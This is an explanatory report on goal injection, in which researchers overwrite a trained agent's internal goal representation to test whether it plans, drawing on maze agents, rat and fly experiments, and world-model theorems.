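# Giving a trained system a new internal goal to test whether it plans

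## What does it mean to give a system a new internal goal?

Goal injection is an experiment on a trained AI system. A researcher finds the internal state that represents the system's current goal, overwrites it with a different goal, leaves the input unchanged, and observes what the system does. A system that reliably reaches a familiar goal may work out a route each time, or it may have learned in training which action goes with which goal. Watching it reach the same goal again will not show which explanation is right, but giving it a goal it never had in training might.

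A toy example introduces most of the terms. An agent, a program that observes a situation and acts on it, is at S in a five-by-five maze. Hash signs are walls and dots are open floor.

```
N  #  #  #  R
.  #  #  #  .
.  .  F  .  .
#  #  .  #  #
S  .  .  #  #
```

R is the top-right corner, which has a green tile. F is a fork. N is the top-left corner, which is an ordinary empty square for now.

On each turn the agent moves one square up, down, left or right. Its *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability that it takes action a in situation s. A neural network computes the policy from a picture of the whole maze. The network learned by reinforcement. Whenever the agent stepped on the green tile, the training program issued a *reward*, a number, and adjusted the network to make the behavior that led there more likely. The agent trained on thousands of mazes, with the walls in new places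 each time and the tile always in the top-right corner. Those mazes are its *training distribution*, and a maze with the tile in any other corner falls outside it.

The trained agent goes from S to R in eight moves: right, right, up, up, right, right, up, up. We can't tell from this path whether the agent is heading for the tile, heading for the top-right corner, or following many local habits that happen to produce the same path.

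### The four steps

*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides redirecting an agent into two steps, which are finding where in the agent the goal is and changing what is there. A test of planning needs two more steps, which are checking that the goal state found there drives behavior and setting a standard for judging what the agent does after the change.

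1. Find a candidate for the represented goal.
2. Show that changing it changes behavior.
3. Set it to an untrained goal, one that training never rewarded or demonstrated.
4. Compare the resulting behavior with a sensible route to that goal.

Here, a "represented goal" means an internal state that stands for the system's target and influences what the system does. The term doesn't imply that the system wants anything. This report keeps the meaning narrow because researchers have no established method for attributing goals to agents, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find technical and conceptual problems both in inferring goals from behavior and in looking for them in internal states.

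To find a candidate, researchers look at the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes layer by layer from each picture of the maze to choose an action. (The network's weights are set during training and stay fixed while the agent runs.) Researchers usually use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict one piece of information from the activations. They show the trained agent many mazes with the tile in various squares, with no reward and no further training of the agent, and record the activations g at one layer. The probe learns a separate list of weights w_k for each square k, computes the score w_k · g for every square, and picks the square with the highest score. If it picks correctly in new mazes, the activations encode the tile's position.

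A probe that can read the tile's location from the activations has not necessarily found the agent's goal. The probe is trained separately from the network, and Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that a successful probe leaves open whether the network uses the information. This is a particular concern in the maze because the tile is visible in the picture, so some layer will almost certainly encode its location, whatever the agent is heading for. It helps to train the same classifier on the raw picture and compare its accuracy with the probe's. If training built "go to the top right" into the weights, the agent may also have no separate record of its target to overwrite, in which case the test stops here.

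The standard intervention for the second step is *activation patching*, in which the researcher replaces some of a network's activations with those recorded on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, overwrites a chosen set of activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the answer shifts toward "Paris". The two sentences differ only in the landmark, so a shift means that the chosen activations carry information about the landmark. In the maze, the researcher could patch in the candidate activations from a picture of the same walls with no tile. If these activations represent the target, the agent should no longer find its way to the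 tile, whereas patching in activations from a maze with different walls but the tile in the usual corner should not change its behavior.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains which claims each kind of evidence can support. A probe supports the claim that information is decodable from a layer. An intervention supports the stronger claim that editing the layer changes behavior under the conditions tested. Neither shows that the researcher has found *the* mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new conditions, such as a goal the system was not trained on.

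For the third step the researcher needs something to write in. One option is patching again, this time from a picture of the same maze with the tile at N. Another is a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to the activations to change behavior. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, give the general recipe: choose a concept, compute its direction in the activations, for instance from the difference between contrasting inputs, and add that direction at chosen layers while the model runs. For the maze,

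v = g(tile at N) − g(tile at R), and then g′ = g + αv,

where α sets the strength. Hand edits are possible too, if the activations form a legible map of the grid. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, made such edits in a real maze agent.

All of these can go wrong. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls steering fragile because its effects depend on the layer, strength, inputs and architecture, and because a vector may activate an unintended feature that goes along with the intended one. For example, a vector meant to encode "top-left corner" might also encode "turn left". A harder, underlying problem is that the researcher has to know how this particular network encodes the new goal, and that encoding may not match any human description. The LessWrong post classes this problem as "ontology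 identification".

The fourth step requires a standard for judging the agent's moves. Arghal and colleagues compare a language model agent's moves in grid worlds with a reference policy from A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, and measure the fraction that are optimal. In goal injection, the reference route leads to the injected goal, regardless of what the picture shows. Sensible moves need not be optimal, though. Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than a missing goal, so an agent that often takes a detour on its way to R should be allowed one on its way to N.

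### The divergence point

The first four moves from S are the same for both corners. At F, the route to R goes right and the route to N goes left. F is the *divergence point*, the first step at which the route to the injected goal requires a different action from the route to the old one. Mini and colleagues call this the "decision square" in mazes where the path to a piece of cheese and the path to the top-right corner separate. When several routes are equally short, let A_old(s) and A_new(s) be the sets of best actions in situation s for the old and new goals. The divergence point is then the first situation in which the two sets have no action in common.

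The four correct moves before F provide no evidence. The turn at F provides some, but an agent that the edit has only confused will also go left about half the time, and after F the only path is a corridor to N. A maze with k two-way forks after the injection is a stricter test, since an agent that guesses at each fork makes every correct turn with probability 1/2^k.

Where the two routes diverge also depends on when the researcher makes the edit. Suppose the agent has already passed F and is at the bottom of the last upward stretch to R. The routes now diverge at the agent's own square, because it would move up to reach R but four squares back to the left and then two up to reach the new goal. If the new goal is instead a square that the agent crosses on its way to R anyway, the routes differ only in where the agent stops.

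### Input, plan and reward

The simplest way to give the agent a new goal is to move the green tile. Many agents also take the goal as a separate input. A *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, g), receives a situation and a goal and returns an action. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) train agents of this type to pursue a commanded goal. Changing the command is ordinary use of such a system. Goal injection instead edits the internal state to represent N while the picture still shows the tile at R. If the agent then goes to N, the cause is the edit rather than anything in the picture.

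Moving the tile may also leave the agent's goal unchanged. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that stay competent in a new situation but pursue an unintended goal. An agent that had learned to go to the top-right corner would walk there skillfully, past a tile in plain view.

A researcher could instead write the turn into the network by raising whatever activations lead to "left" at F, or write in a whole path. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, edited the planned route of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After such an edit the agent may well end up at N, but the researcher supplied all or much of the route. A goal edit specifies only a destination. To check whether an edit changed the goal or the action,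 the researcher can repeat it in a second maze with different walls. An agent with a new goal should make different moves and arrive at the same corner, while an agent with only a changed action will make the same move as before, even into a wall.

Another approach is to retrain the agent with the reward at N until it learns to go there. But during this training the agent can also store the link between "N" and "left at F", which the test is supposed to rule out. *Searching for Goals*, a blog post about an agent in a survival game, also distinguishes editing the activations that might represent a goal from fine-tuning on new rewards.

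### How new is the goal?

N is a *new place for a familiar target*. The agent has reached green tiles thousands of times, but never in that corner. It may well have passed through the corner while exploring, because "untrained" means only that training never rewarded or demonstrated reaching the goal. The maze agent of Langosco and colleagues was trained with the cheese always in the upper right, so it has a goal of this kind when the cheese is placed elsewhere.

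A *new combination of trained parts* is a larger step. Suppose training had rewarded the agent for picking up a key in some mazes and for reaching the tile in others, but never for picking up the key and then reaching the tile. "Key, then tile" would be an untrained goal, even though the agent had been trained on each part. One of the grids that Arghal and colleagues built has this structure, with a locked door that keeps the agent from its goal until it collects the key.

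A *new kind of goal* cannot be built from such parts. This agent has only ever earned reward by reaching a destination, and "stay as far from the tile as possible" and "step on every open square" are not destinations. There may therefore be nothing to write in the third step of the test. A network that encodes its target as a grid position plausibly has a setting for N, whether or not training ever used it, but no obvious setting for "every open square". The agent could therefore fail at this grade because its network has no code for the goal, even if it can plan.

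Assigning a grade requires a good record of the system's training. The toy agent's record is complete, but a language model's is far too large to work with. *Searching for Goals* also raises the possibility that agents built on language models have already learned goals about anything a researcher might want to redirect them to.

### What counts as planning

Bush and colleagues define planning narrowly enough to test for it. A plan is a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence how it acts. It must do all this at the time of decision, so "background planning", in which an agent consults a model of its environment during training to improve its policy, does not count.

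If the target is at N and the agent is at S, a planning agent would form at least two candidate plans, one that turns right at F and one that turns left. It would predict that the first ends at R and the second at N, and it would act on the second.

This definition of planning requires a system to predict the consequences of actions, but not by any particular method. Reinforcement learning researchers usually reserve the word "planning" for agents with an explicit world model, a component that simulates what actions would do, as in the game-playing program MuZero. Bush and colleagues drop that condition because the network they study has no such component and might predict consequences in some other way. Their definition is otherwise close to older ones. Classical AI treats planning as a search for actions that lead to a goal state, and neuroscientists describe it as choosing actions by the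 desirability of their outcomes. Planning is *general-purpose* if the same process can be used for many different goals, including ones the system wasn't trained to pursue.

Evaluation is the hardest condition to meet. An agent could store a complete route to each corner and follow the matching one when its represented goal is N. A sequence of actions would then guide its behavior, but the agent would not have predicted where that sequence led. *Searching for Goals* describes a simpler mechanism, "goal-conditioned reflexes", in which the goal selects a reaction to the present situation without any long-range reasoning. A researcher who carries out the four steps observes the edit and the route but not any evaluation, so a sensible walk to N is evidence of planning only to the extent that stored routes and reflexes could not have produced it.

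## Why would reaching an untrained goal count against memorized responses?

The simplest alternative to planning is a lookup table. Each row is a *memorized goal-action pairing*, which stores an action for a particular goal and situation. The system looks up the action without working out its consequences. In the toy maze, one row would be "if the target is at R and the agent is at F, go right". Training created rows for R, because it rewarded moves that led there, but none for N. If a researcher then sets the represented goal to N and the agent walks to N, the left turn at F can't have come from a row for N.

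The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A table of memorized pairings has rows only for goals that training rewarded or demonstrated.
2. Training never rewarded or demonstrated reaching goal G.
3. With G as its represented goal, the system takes a correct route to G, and does so more reliably than it could by guessing or by reusing rows for other goals.
4. Therefore, something other than the table produces the route.

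This rules out one explanation without establishing another. Planning could have produced the route, but so could several cheaper mechanisms.

The argument is also weaker for a neural network than for a literal table, because a network computes some action from any activations, while a table returns nothing when a row is missing. Given a new target, the network might fall back on what it learned for R and walk there instead. If the new target were a square on the way to R, the agent would reach it anyway, and its arrival would not show that it had planned.

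A network may also generalize between similar goals. If training had put the tile in hundreds of different squares, the network could choose the correct turn for a new square by blending its responses to neighboring squares. The first premise is then only roughly true, since the network has something close to a row for a goal it was never trained on. The argument is strongest when the most similar trained goals require an action at the divergence point that is wrong for the new goal.

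### How strong is the evidence from one correct route?

If the route to a new goal has six two-way junctions, an agent that guesses at each one has a 1/64 chance of reaching the goal, or about 1.6%. If a trained route takes the same turns at the first four junctions, the agent can get those right from memory and has to guess only at the last two, so its chance rises to 1/4. In general, if a trained route takes the same turns at m of the k junctions, the chance is 1/2^(k−m).

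Reaching the new goal counts against memorized responses only to the extent that another explanation makes that result more likely. Suppose an agent that works out its routes would reach the new goal 90% of the time. If no junctions are shared, one success is about 58 times as likely from that agent as from one that guesses (0.9 ÷ 1/64). If four are shared, it is only 3.6 times as likely (0.9 ÷ 1/4), which is weak evidence.

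Repeating the test helps rule out luck. If the agent has a 1/4 chance of guessing correctly in each maze, it would succeed in all five by luck once in 1,024 attempts. This assumes the guesses are independent, which they may not be. If the edit has only made the agent turn left whenever it can't rely on memory, the agent will succeed in every maze where the last two turns are to the left.

Guessing is also the easiest alternative to rule out. An agent that always prefers the turn pointing toward its target might be right at 80% of junctions without knowing where the corridors lead. It would get through six junctions 26% of the time, so the agent that works out routes would be only about 3.4 times as likely to succeed.

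### The same question about rats

Psychologists argued about memorized responses in animals for decades before anyone could edit a neural network. *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze* describes the early view, held by theorists such as Thorndike and Hull, that an animal learns to associate a stimulus with a response and that events following the response strengthen the association. The rival view was that the animal expects a particular outcome and acts to obtain or avoid it.

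Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik challenged the early view in 1930 with a rat maze experiment. Ormrod (2008) describes three groups of rats, one that found food in the maze every day, one that never did, and one that found it only from day 11 onward. Each rat ran the maze once a day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, and on day 12 the rats that had found food just once performed as well as those that had found it every day. If reward had to strengthen each correct turn, they should have needed many more rewarded runs. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout without reward but hadn't used that knowledge until they had a reason to. Psychologists call this *latent learning*. Tolman's 1948 article on "cognitive maps" drew on maze experiments with rats, and Delmore (2024) notes in *Re-charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that the article is known as an early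 demonstration that behaviorism didn't fit the evidence.

The result is good evidence of learning without reward, but it doesn't show that the rats worked out a route on day 12. They had already run the same maze many times, so no rat had to assemble a path it had never taken. A rat could have stored the fact that a certain turn usually leads to the goal box, which would have been enough to select that turn once the box became valuable. A successor representation, a stored table of how often each state follows each other state, works this way, and revaluation experiments with people try to distinguish it from planning. The rats also discovered the new goal by eating there on day 11, whereas goal injection gives the system no such experience.

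In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) changed the value of an outcome and withheld that outcome during the test. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food and also received a second type that didn't depend on pressing. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and in strict alternation in another. Adams and Dickinson then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had pressed for, and gave control rats an aversion to the other food. During the test, all the rats could press the lever, but pressing it produced nothing.

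The lever delivered no food during the test, so the rats couldn't learn a new link between pressing and a nasty taste. The control rats had also acquired an aversion, but to a different food, so a general loss of appetite couldn't explain a difference between the groups. The rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the controls, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. If the rats had stored only a link from "lever" to "press", with no record of what pressing produces, the two groups would have pressed equally.

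The amount of training matters too. *Investigating habits* describes this reduction in animals that had not trained much beyond first learning the task. In this literature, a habit is a response that doesn't depend on any representation of the outcome. The same lever press can therefore be goal-directed in one animal and a habit in another, so the result of testing an agent at one stage of training may not apply at another.

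Outcome devaluation is an undemanding test of planning. When a familiar outcome lost value, the rats made a familiar single-press response less often. They did not have to find a new route.

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, extended the test to a sequence of two actions. Sixteen thirsty rats learned a sequence such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, first for water and then, in a single session, for a sugar solution. Half the rats received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes illness, immediately after the sugar session. The other half received it six hours later, too late to turn them against the sugar. In a test the next day with no reward, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others, but the two groups performed the first action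 equally often.

If a rat had traced its first action forward to sugar it no longer wanted, it should have cut back on both actions. In a second experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half tasted the sugar again before the test. Tasting it again made those rats perform the first action less. So the rats may well have been able to connect the first action to the sugar two steps later, but the part of the brain controlling that action did not yet reflect the sugar's lower value. Balleine and colleagues conclude that actions close to the reward respond directly to a change in its value, while earlier actions depend on the value the animal has experienced. An edit to a network's goal could fail similarly, by changing the parts that control the last step but not those that control the first.

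### A goal no rat had ever had

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, came closest to giving an animal a new internal goal. They changed the animals' bodily state but not the cues.

Twelve rats were trained with three metal levers. When the salt lever slid into the chamber, a tube delivered an intensely salty solution into the rat's mouth. A second lever predicted sugar in the same way, and a third predicted nothing. The rats didn't have to do anything to receive either solution. After at least 50 pairings, they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

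Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without the solutions. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats approached, grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. The rats pushed it down over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their responses to the other two levers barely changed, so the drugs had not simply made all levers attractive. When the rats' sodium levels returned to normal, much of the attraction disappeared.

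No past reward could have stored "approach the salt lever", because the rats had only ever tasted that solution as disgusting. This is the missing-row argument in a clean form. Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a formula in which the present bodily state modifies a learned value:

Ṽ(s_t) = (r_t + log κ) + γV(s_{t+1}).

Here r_t is the learned value of the cue, κ is a factor set by the current bodily state, and the last term is the discounted value of what comes next. In the training state κ equals 1, so log κ is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. If the learned value were −2 and log κ rose to 5, the first term would rise from −2 to 3 without any new learning.

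The formula describes a change of value and contains no search for a way to get salt, nor did the experiment require one. The rats were presented with the lever, and nibbling it had never produced salt. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier reports that rats in a first salt appetite failed to perform actions that would have obtained salt until they had tasted it in the new state. Other studies did find that such rats press a lever paired with salt, or return to a place where they had received it. Robinson and Berridge think the important factor is a distinctive cue that can become attractive in its own right.

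Robinson and Berridge chose sodium deficiency because it was new to these rats, but wild animals often experience it. Evolution may also have prepared the rats' brains to seek salt, in which case the goal was not entirely untrained. A network has no separate evolutionary history, but the same problem arises if an earlier phase of its training prepared it for a goal and the researcher counts only the rewards in a later phase.

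### Belief and desire

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set out criteria for calling an animal's action intentional, which required experimental evidence that a belief and a desire explain it. The *belief criterion* requires the action to depend on the causal link between the action and its outcome. The *desire criterion* requires it to also depend on how much the animal currently values that outcome. An animal would fail the belief criterion if it kept approaching food after the experimenter had arranged for food to arrive only when it stayed away. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* gives a later version without the terms "belief" and "desire", defining goal-directed action as combining knowledge of an action's consequences with the value of its outcome.

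The lever pressing of Adams and Dickinson's rats meets the desire criterion. In the salt-lever experiment, the rats' attraction to the lever shows a change in what they wanted, but does not show whether they believed that approaching it would bring salt. In goal injection, editing the represented goal tests the desire criterion, and repeating the edit in a maze with different walls tests something like the belief criterion.

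Even an action that meets both criteria may involve very little planning. A rat could connect one press with one pellet, and want the pellet, without comparing two sequences of actions.

### What an agent must encode to reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what an agent must have learned about its environment if it can achieve a wide range of goals there. They proved that such an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct how the environment works.

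The environment has a finite number of states. The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ is P_ss′(a), and a *world model* is an approximation of these probabilities, which stay fixed over time. The agent sees the full state and can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. It is a deterministic, goal-conditioned policy that can use the whole history so far.

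Two numbers describe how capable the agent is:

- **Goal depth, n.** A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the key, then the door", or a choice between sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
- **Failure rate, δ.** The agent's chance of achieving any goal up to depth n must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best policy succeeds with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed with probability at least 0.72.

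To see how choices reveal probabilities, suppose that the floor at F in the toy maze is slippery, so that moving right there works only with probability p. The researcher doesn't know p and can observe only what the agent does. The researcher gives the agent, standing at S, a goal with two alternatives:

- start by moving up, then try to move right from F ten times and succeed *at most* k times, or
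- start by moving down, then try ten times and succeed *more than* k times.

Both opening moves run into a wall, so they only mark which alternative the agent is pursuing. The agent must return to F after each attempt, but it can't influence whether an attempt works. It can only decide which alternative to choose, and the best choice is the more probable one.

Suppose p is 0.7. The probability of at most six successes is 0.35, and the probability of at most seven is 0.62. If the researcher repeats the question with k rising from 0 to 10, an optimal agent chooses "more than k" up to k = 6 and switches to "at most k" at k = 7. The switch gives an estimate of 7/10 for p.

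A less capable agent gives a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.5, the agent may choose the less likely alternative as long as its probability is at least half that of the more likely one. It could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

More attempts make the estimate more precise. Each attempt adds two subgoals, one for taking the action at F and one for the outcome, and the opening move adds one more, so N attempts give a depth of 2N + 1. Richens and colleagues proved that the error of the estimate P̂ satisfies

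|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the depth of 101 means 50 attempts. The top of the fraction is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the bottom is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The square root of 0.5/90 is about 0.075, so the estimate must be between about 0.425 and 0.575.

Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, gives the same precision at a depth of 901 as an agent with δ = 0.1 does at a depth of 101. Rare events are harder to estimate precisely. For P = 0.01, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard.

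Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

### One-step goals and hidden states

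By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that when the agent must satisfy each goal immediately after its first action, even perfect performance on all such goals puts no useful limit on any transition probability. If the goal is "be one square to the right on the next step", the agent needs to know only that moving right is the best option, whether the move works 60% or 99% of the time. A table with one action for each goal and situation is enough, so success on one-step goals could come from memorized pairings.

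*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can't fully see. The proof for random choices requires δ to be below 1/2, because an agent that flips a coin between the two alternatives always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices carry no information about p.

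Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. The agent chooses between "succeed on every one of r attempts" and "fail on every one of s attempts", which have probabilities p^r and (1 − p)^s. Suppose an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row. Then p must be between about 0.276 and 0.318. With goals of this form, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than 1/√n.

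The extension to hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually return to the right state and try again, and does as well as any other agent. It only needs to reason at the first step, when it must pick the more likely alternative. The goals also refer to the true states rather than to what the agent sees, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals referred to observations, an agent in a world where everything looks the same would not need to know the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

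### Encoding a model and using it

The theorem shows that a capable agent's policy *encodes* a model of the world. Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't show that the agent uses that model, for example to plan. The proof depends only on which action follows from which history and goal, and the same actions could come from searching through possible futures or from stored answers.

Storing answers for the goals in the proof would not take much room. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has at most 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. Estimating each one with 50 attempts takes 51 questions, one for each k from 0 to 50, so 102,000 stored opening moves would answer all of them. Anyone with the whole table could estimate the environment's probabilities from it, even though an agent using it never predicts anything when it acts.

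The theorem also doesn't depend on whether the goals are untrained. It applies equally to an agent that was rewarded in training for every goal in the proof. But if an agent does well on deep goals that were never rewarded or demonstrated in training, the theorem implies that its policy encodes the environment's dynamics, and the missing-row argument implies that the agent can't have acquired that information by memorizing answers to those goals. This leaves open what the agent does with the information when it makes a decision.

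Failure to reach the new goal is less informative than success. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent could learn an accurate world model and still perform badly because of planning errors, and their method might then fail to detect that model.

The theorem also concerns goals that the agent receives as input, not goals that a researcher writes into its internal state. A researcher could treat each possible edit as an input. The theorem would then apply if the edits made the agent perform well on goals such as "succeed at most 25 times in 50 attempts", which is a much stricter requirement than sending it to a new square. An agent can also perform very well on the goals it receives without having any single internal state that a researcher could overwrite to give it a different goal.

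## Which mechanisms can reach a new goal without planning?

An agent with no stored answer for a new goal may still be able to reach it with little computation. It might turn until it faces the target, look up how often it usually ends up there, or reuse what it learned about similar goals. A table of memorized goal-action pairs does none of this. These methods still don't count as planning, because an agent can use them without forming possible routes and predicting where each one leads.

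### Steering by comparison

Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, moved a goal signal inside the brains of fruit flies. (An allocentric direction is relative to the world, like "north", and an egocentric one is relative to the body, like "left".) Each fly, its body fixed in place, walked on an air-cushioned ball in front of a screen showing a vertical blue bar. The bar moved around the screen as the fly turned, as the sun would move across the view of an animal turning outdoors. Flies in this setup often pick a seemingly arbitrary direction relative to the bar and keep to it for hundreds of body lengths.

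Two groups of neurons track directions while a fly does this. In each group, a patch of high activity, or "bump", shifts position as the direction changes. The bump in the EPG neurons follows the fly's heading. To find out what the FC2 neurons track, Mussells Pires and colleagues suddenly moved the bar by 90°, which made the fly seem to face a new direction. The EPG bump moved by about 90°. In trials where the fly then turned back to its old heading, the FC2 bump had stayed in place on average, as it should if it marks the direction the fly is trying to keep. Only 7% of trials met the strict criteria for this analysis, but looser criteria that included 59% of trials gave much the same result.

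Mussells Pires and colleagues next changed the bump directly. They gave the FC2 neurons a light-sensitive protein and used a laser to place the bump at one of two positions, about half the width of the brain structure apart. At that distance, the fly's headings should differ by about 180°. In 16 flies, they differed by 166° on average. In ten control flies without the protein, the laser didn't measurably change FC2 activity, and headings at the two positions overlapped more, so light or heat from the laser can't explain the effect. Attraction to the bar can't explain it either, because the same laser position led different flies to head in different directions relative to the bar. Each fly's compass has its own offset from the bar, and the goal signal seems to share that offset.

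This is goal injection in a living brain, because only the internal signal changed while the bar worked as usual. Nobody had rewarded the flies for walking in either direction, but flies adopt arbitrary headings on their own, so the injected goal was at most a new heading, which is a kind of goal they already had.

The PFL3 neurons receive both signals and drive turning. Mussells Pires and colleagues model the firing rate of each one as

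f( cos(H − H_pref) + d cos(G − G_pref) ).

H is the fly's heading and G its goal direction. H_pref and G_pref are the heading and goal that this neuron responds to most, d is the relative strength of the goal input, and f converts the total input into a firing rate. In the model, the 24 neurons form twelve pairs. Both neurons in a pair receive the same goal input but respond most to different headings, and one drives left turns and the other right turns.

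Suppose that angles run clockwise from north and the goal is east, at 90°. The right-turning neurons, as a group, are then most active when the fly heads about 20°, and the left-turning ones when it heads about 160°. The fly therefore turns right at 20° and left at 160°, toward east in both cases. At 90° the two groups are equally active and it walks straight. The net turning signal is roughly proportional to sin(G − H), where G is the goal direction and H is the fly's heading, so it is strong when the fly is 90° off course and weak when it is 10° off.

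Mussells Pires and colleagues also activated the PFL3 neurons on one side only, and the flies usually turned to that side. This edit changes an action, because it pushes the fly the same way whatever its heading. Moving the FC2 bump changes the goal, and the fly then turns left or right depending on which way it is facing.

The smallest circuit in *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* (Mitchell and Webb, 2026) has three compass neurons, three goal neurons and six steering neurons. It needs three compass neurons because firing rates can't be negative, so two neurons could represent only the directions between their own. Three spaced around the circle can represent any direction. In simulation, this circuit followed a goal direction that wandered at random. It stores no action for any particular goal, and compares heading with goal in the same way for every angle, including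 angles it has never had as a goal. Reaching an untrained direction is therefore not evidence that a system like this plans.

Mitchell and Webb's faulty circuits show how easily a test can mislead. One had compass neurons at 0°, 60° and 120°, which leaves most of the circle uncovered. It seemed to follow the wandering goal fairly well, but when Mitchell and Webb moved the goal slowly around the whole circle, it settled at only two headings, near 60° and 240°. Such a circuit might have passed the laser experiment, which used only two positions about half a circle apart. In a broader test, a memory task, Mussells Pires and colleagues blew air at flies from six directions in turn, and some flies held all six headings after the air stopped.

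A test with an obstacle would distinguish steering from planning more clearly. No fly in these experiments had to make a detour, so this part of the argument is an inference from how the circuit works. Suppose an agent that steers by comparison starts at S in the maze below, and a researcher sets its target to N.

```
N  #  #  #  R
.  #  #  #  .
.  #  S  .  .
.  #  .  #  #
.  .  .  #  #
```

N is up and to the left, but walls block both directions. The only route starts with two steps down, away from N. After one step down, the steering rule would send the agent back up. An agent that works out routes would keep going down, then go left along the bottom and up to N. The correct first move also differs from the first move toward R, so a habit left over from training can't produce it.

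In the toy maze from the start of this report, the result would depend on where the agent was when the researcher made the edit. At F, the way up is blocked and the way left leads to N, so a steering agent would reach N. At S, N is straight up behind a wall and the route begins with two steps to the right, so the same agent would take one step and turn back.

Testing a real fly with one wall wouldn't show whether it plans. A fly that got past might have followed the edge, which could be another reflex. A fly that failed might have had no destination to plan for, since the flies on the ball were keeping a direction rather than heading to a place. Mussells Pires and colleagues speculate, however, that the same circuit guides insects toward places.

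### The successor representation

Steering fails around corners because it uses no information about which places connect. A *successor representation* stores that information in a form the system can quickly use for new goals.

The derivation in *Reward Bases*, an article about learning with several types of reward, starts from the value of a state, which is the total reward the agent expects from there on. Let r list the reward in each state, let T hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's usual behavior, and let γ be a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Then

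V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + ...

The first term is the reward here, the second is the expected reward one step ahead, and so on. Every term contains r, so

V = (I + γT + γ²T² + ...)r = Mr.

The identity matrix I counts the starting state once. Each entry of M is the agent's expected number of visits to one state from a given starting state, with later visits discounted. An agent that has stored M can evaluate a new goal by changing r, which describes which states are worth reaching, and multiplying M by the new r.

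For example, suppose that a hall opens onto a left room and a right room. The left room leads to a cellar and the right room to an attic, where each walk ends. The agent has explored at random, choosing each room half the time, and γ is 0.9. Its stored table is:

| Starting from | Left room | Right room | Cellar | Attic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Left room | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
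| Right room | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The cellar has never held a reward. A researcher makes it the goal by setting its entry in r to 1 and all others to 0. The left room then scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the right room scores 0, so the agent in the hall goes left. If the researcher chooses the attic instead, the scores swap and the agent goes right. The agent chooses correctly for both goals on the first try, without looking ahead to what lies beyond the rooms. The same calculation also works for outcome devaluation, since lowering one entry of r lowers the value of every state that leads there.

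The agent can build the table from experience, one step at a time. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, give the update for a move from state s to state s′:

M(s,:) ← M(s,:) + α[1_s + γM(s′,:) − M(s,:)].

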